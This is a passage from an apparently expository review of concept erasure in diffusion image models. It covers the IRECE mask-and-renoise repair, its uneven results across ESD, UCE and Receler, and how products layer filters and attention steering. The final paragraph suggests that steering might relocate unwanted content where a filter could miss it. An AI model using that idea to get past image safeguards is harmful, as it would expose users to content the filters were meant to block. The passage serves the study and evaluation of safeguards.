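The benchmark comes with a repair step called IRECE, which is close to suppressing a prominent region. About a fifth of the way through generation, it uses the cross-attention maps for the target's name to build a DAAM-style mask, M, and replaces the latent inside it with fresh noise:

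x′ = (1 − M) ⊙ x + M ⊙ noise

The erased model then finishes generating the image. The reproduction rate fell to 35.1% for ESD, 54.5% for UCE and 42.2% for Receler with latents from the erased model and an empty prompt. These are drops of 40 to 58 percentage points, though the abstract describes the reduction as "up to 40%".

The target still appeared in a third to a half of the pictures, and the reason isn't known. The mask may have missed part of the object, the surroundings may have led the model to draw it again, or a new one may have formed elsewhere. The detector searched the whole picture, so it could have caught an airplane in a new place, but Weng and colleagues report only whether it found one. Comparing the object's position before and after could settle the question. Adding noise to a random region of the same size would show how much the attention map contributes.

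The repair's effect varied widely by target. With ESD, it lowered the rate for trucks from 90.7% to 9.3%, but for automobiles only from 98.0% to 62.7%. It also helped ESD less when the prompt named the target, lowering the average from about 57% to 44%, perhaps because the prompt helped the object form again in the cleared region. Weng and colleagues tested the repair only on inverted latents, and they offer only examples as evidence that it preserves the rest of the picture.

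### Safeguards in deployed systems

Products can combine several safeguards, which Tan and colleagues sort into filters on prompts or finished pictures, changes to the model's weights, and steering during generation. According to Xie and colleagues, companies often filter finished pictures. Stable Diffusion comes with a checker that does this. *Safe Latent Diffusion* left the checker out of its scoring because the checker raised too many false alarms, but considered it suitable for warning users.

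The attention-steering studies used research versions of models such as Stable Diffusion and FLUX, so they don show that any company steers attention in a product. They also tested steering without the filters a product might use alongside it. If steering moved unwanted content into a small background object, a filter tuned to the main subject could miss it, even if the same filter would have blocked the unsteered image. Finding out whether this happens would require testing the complete system.
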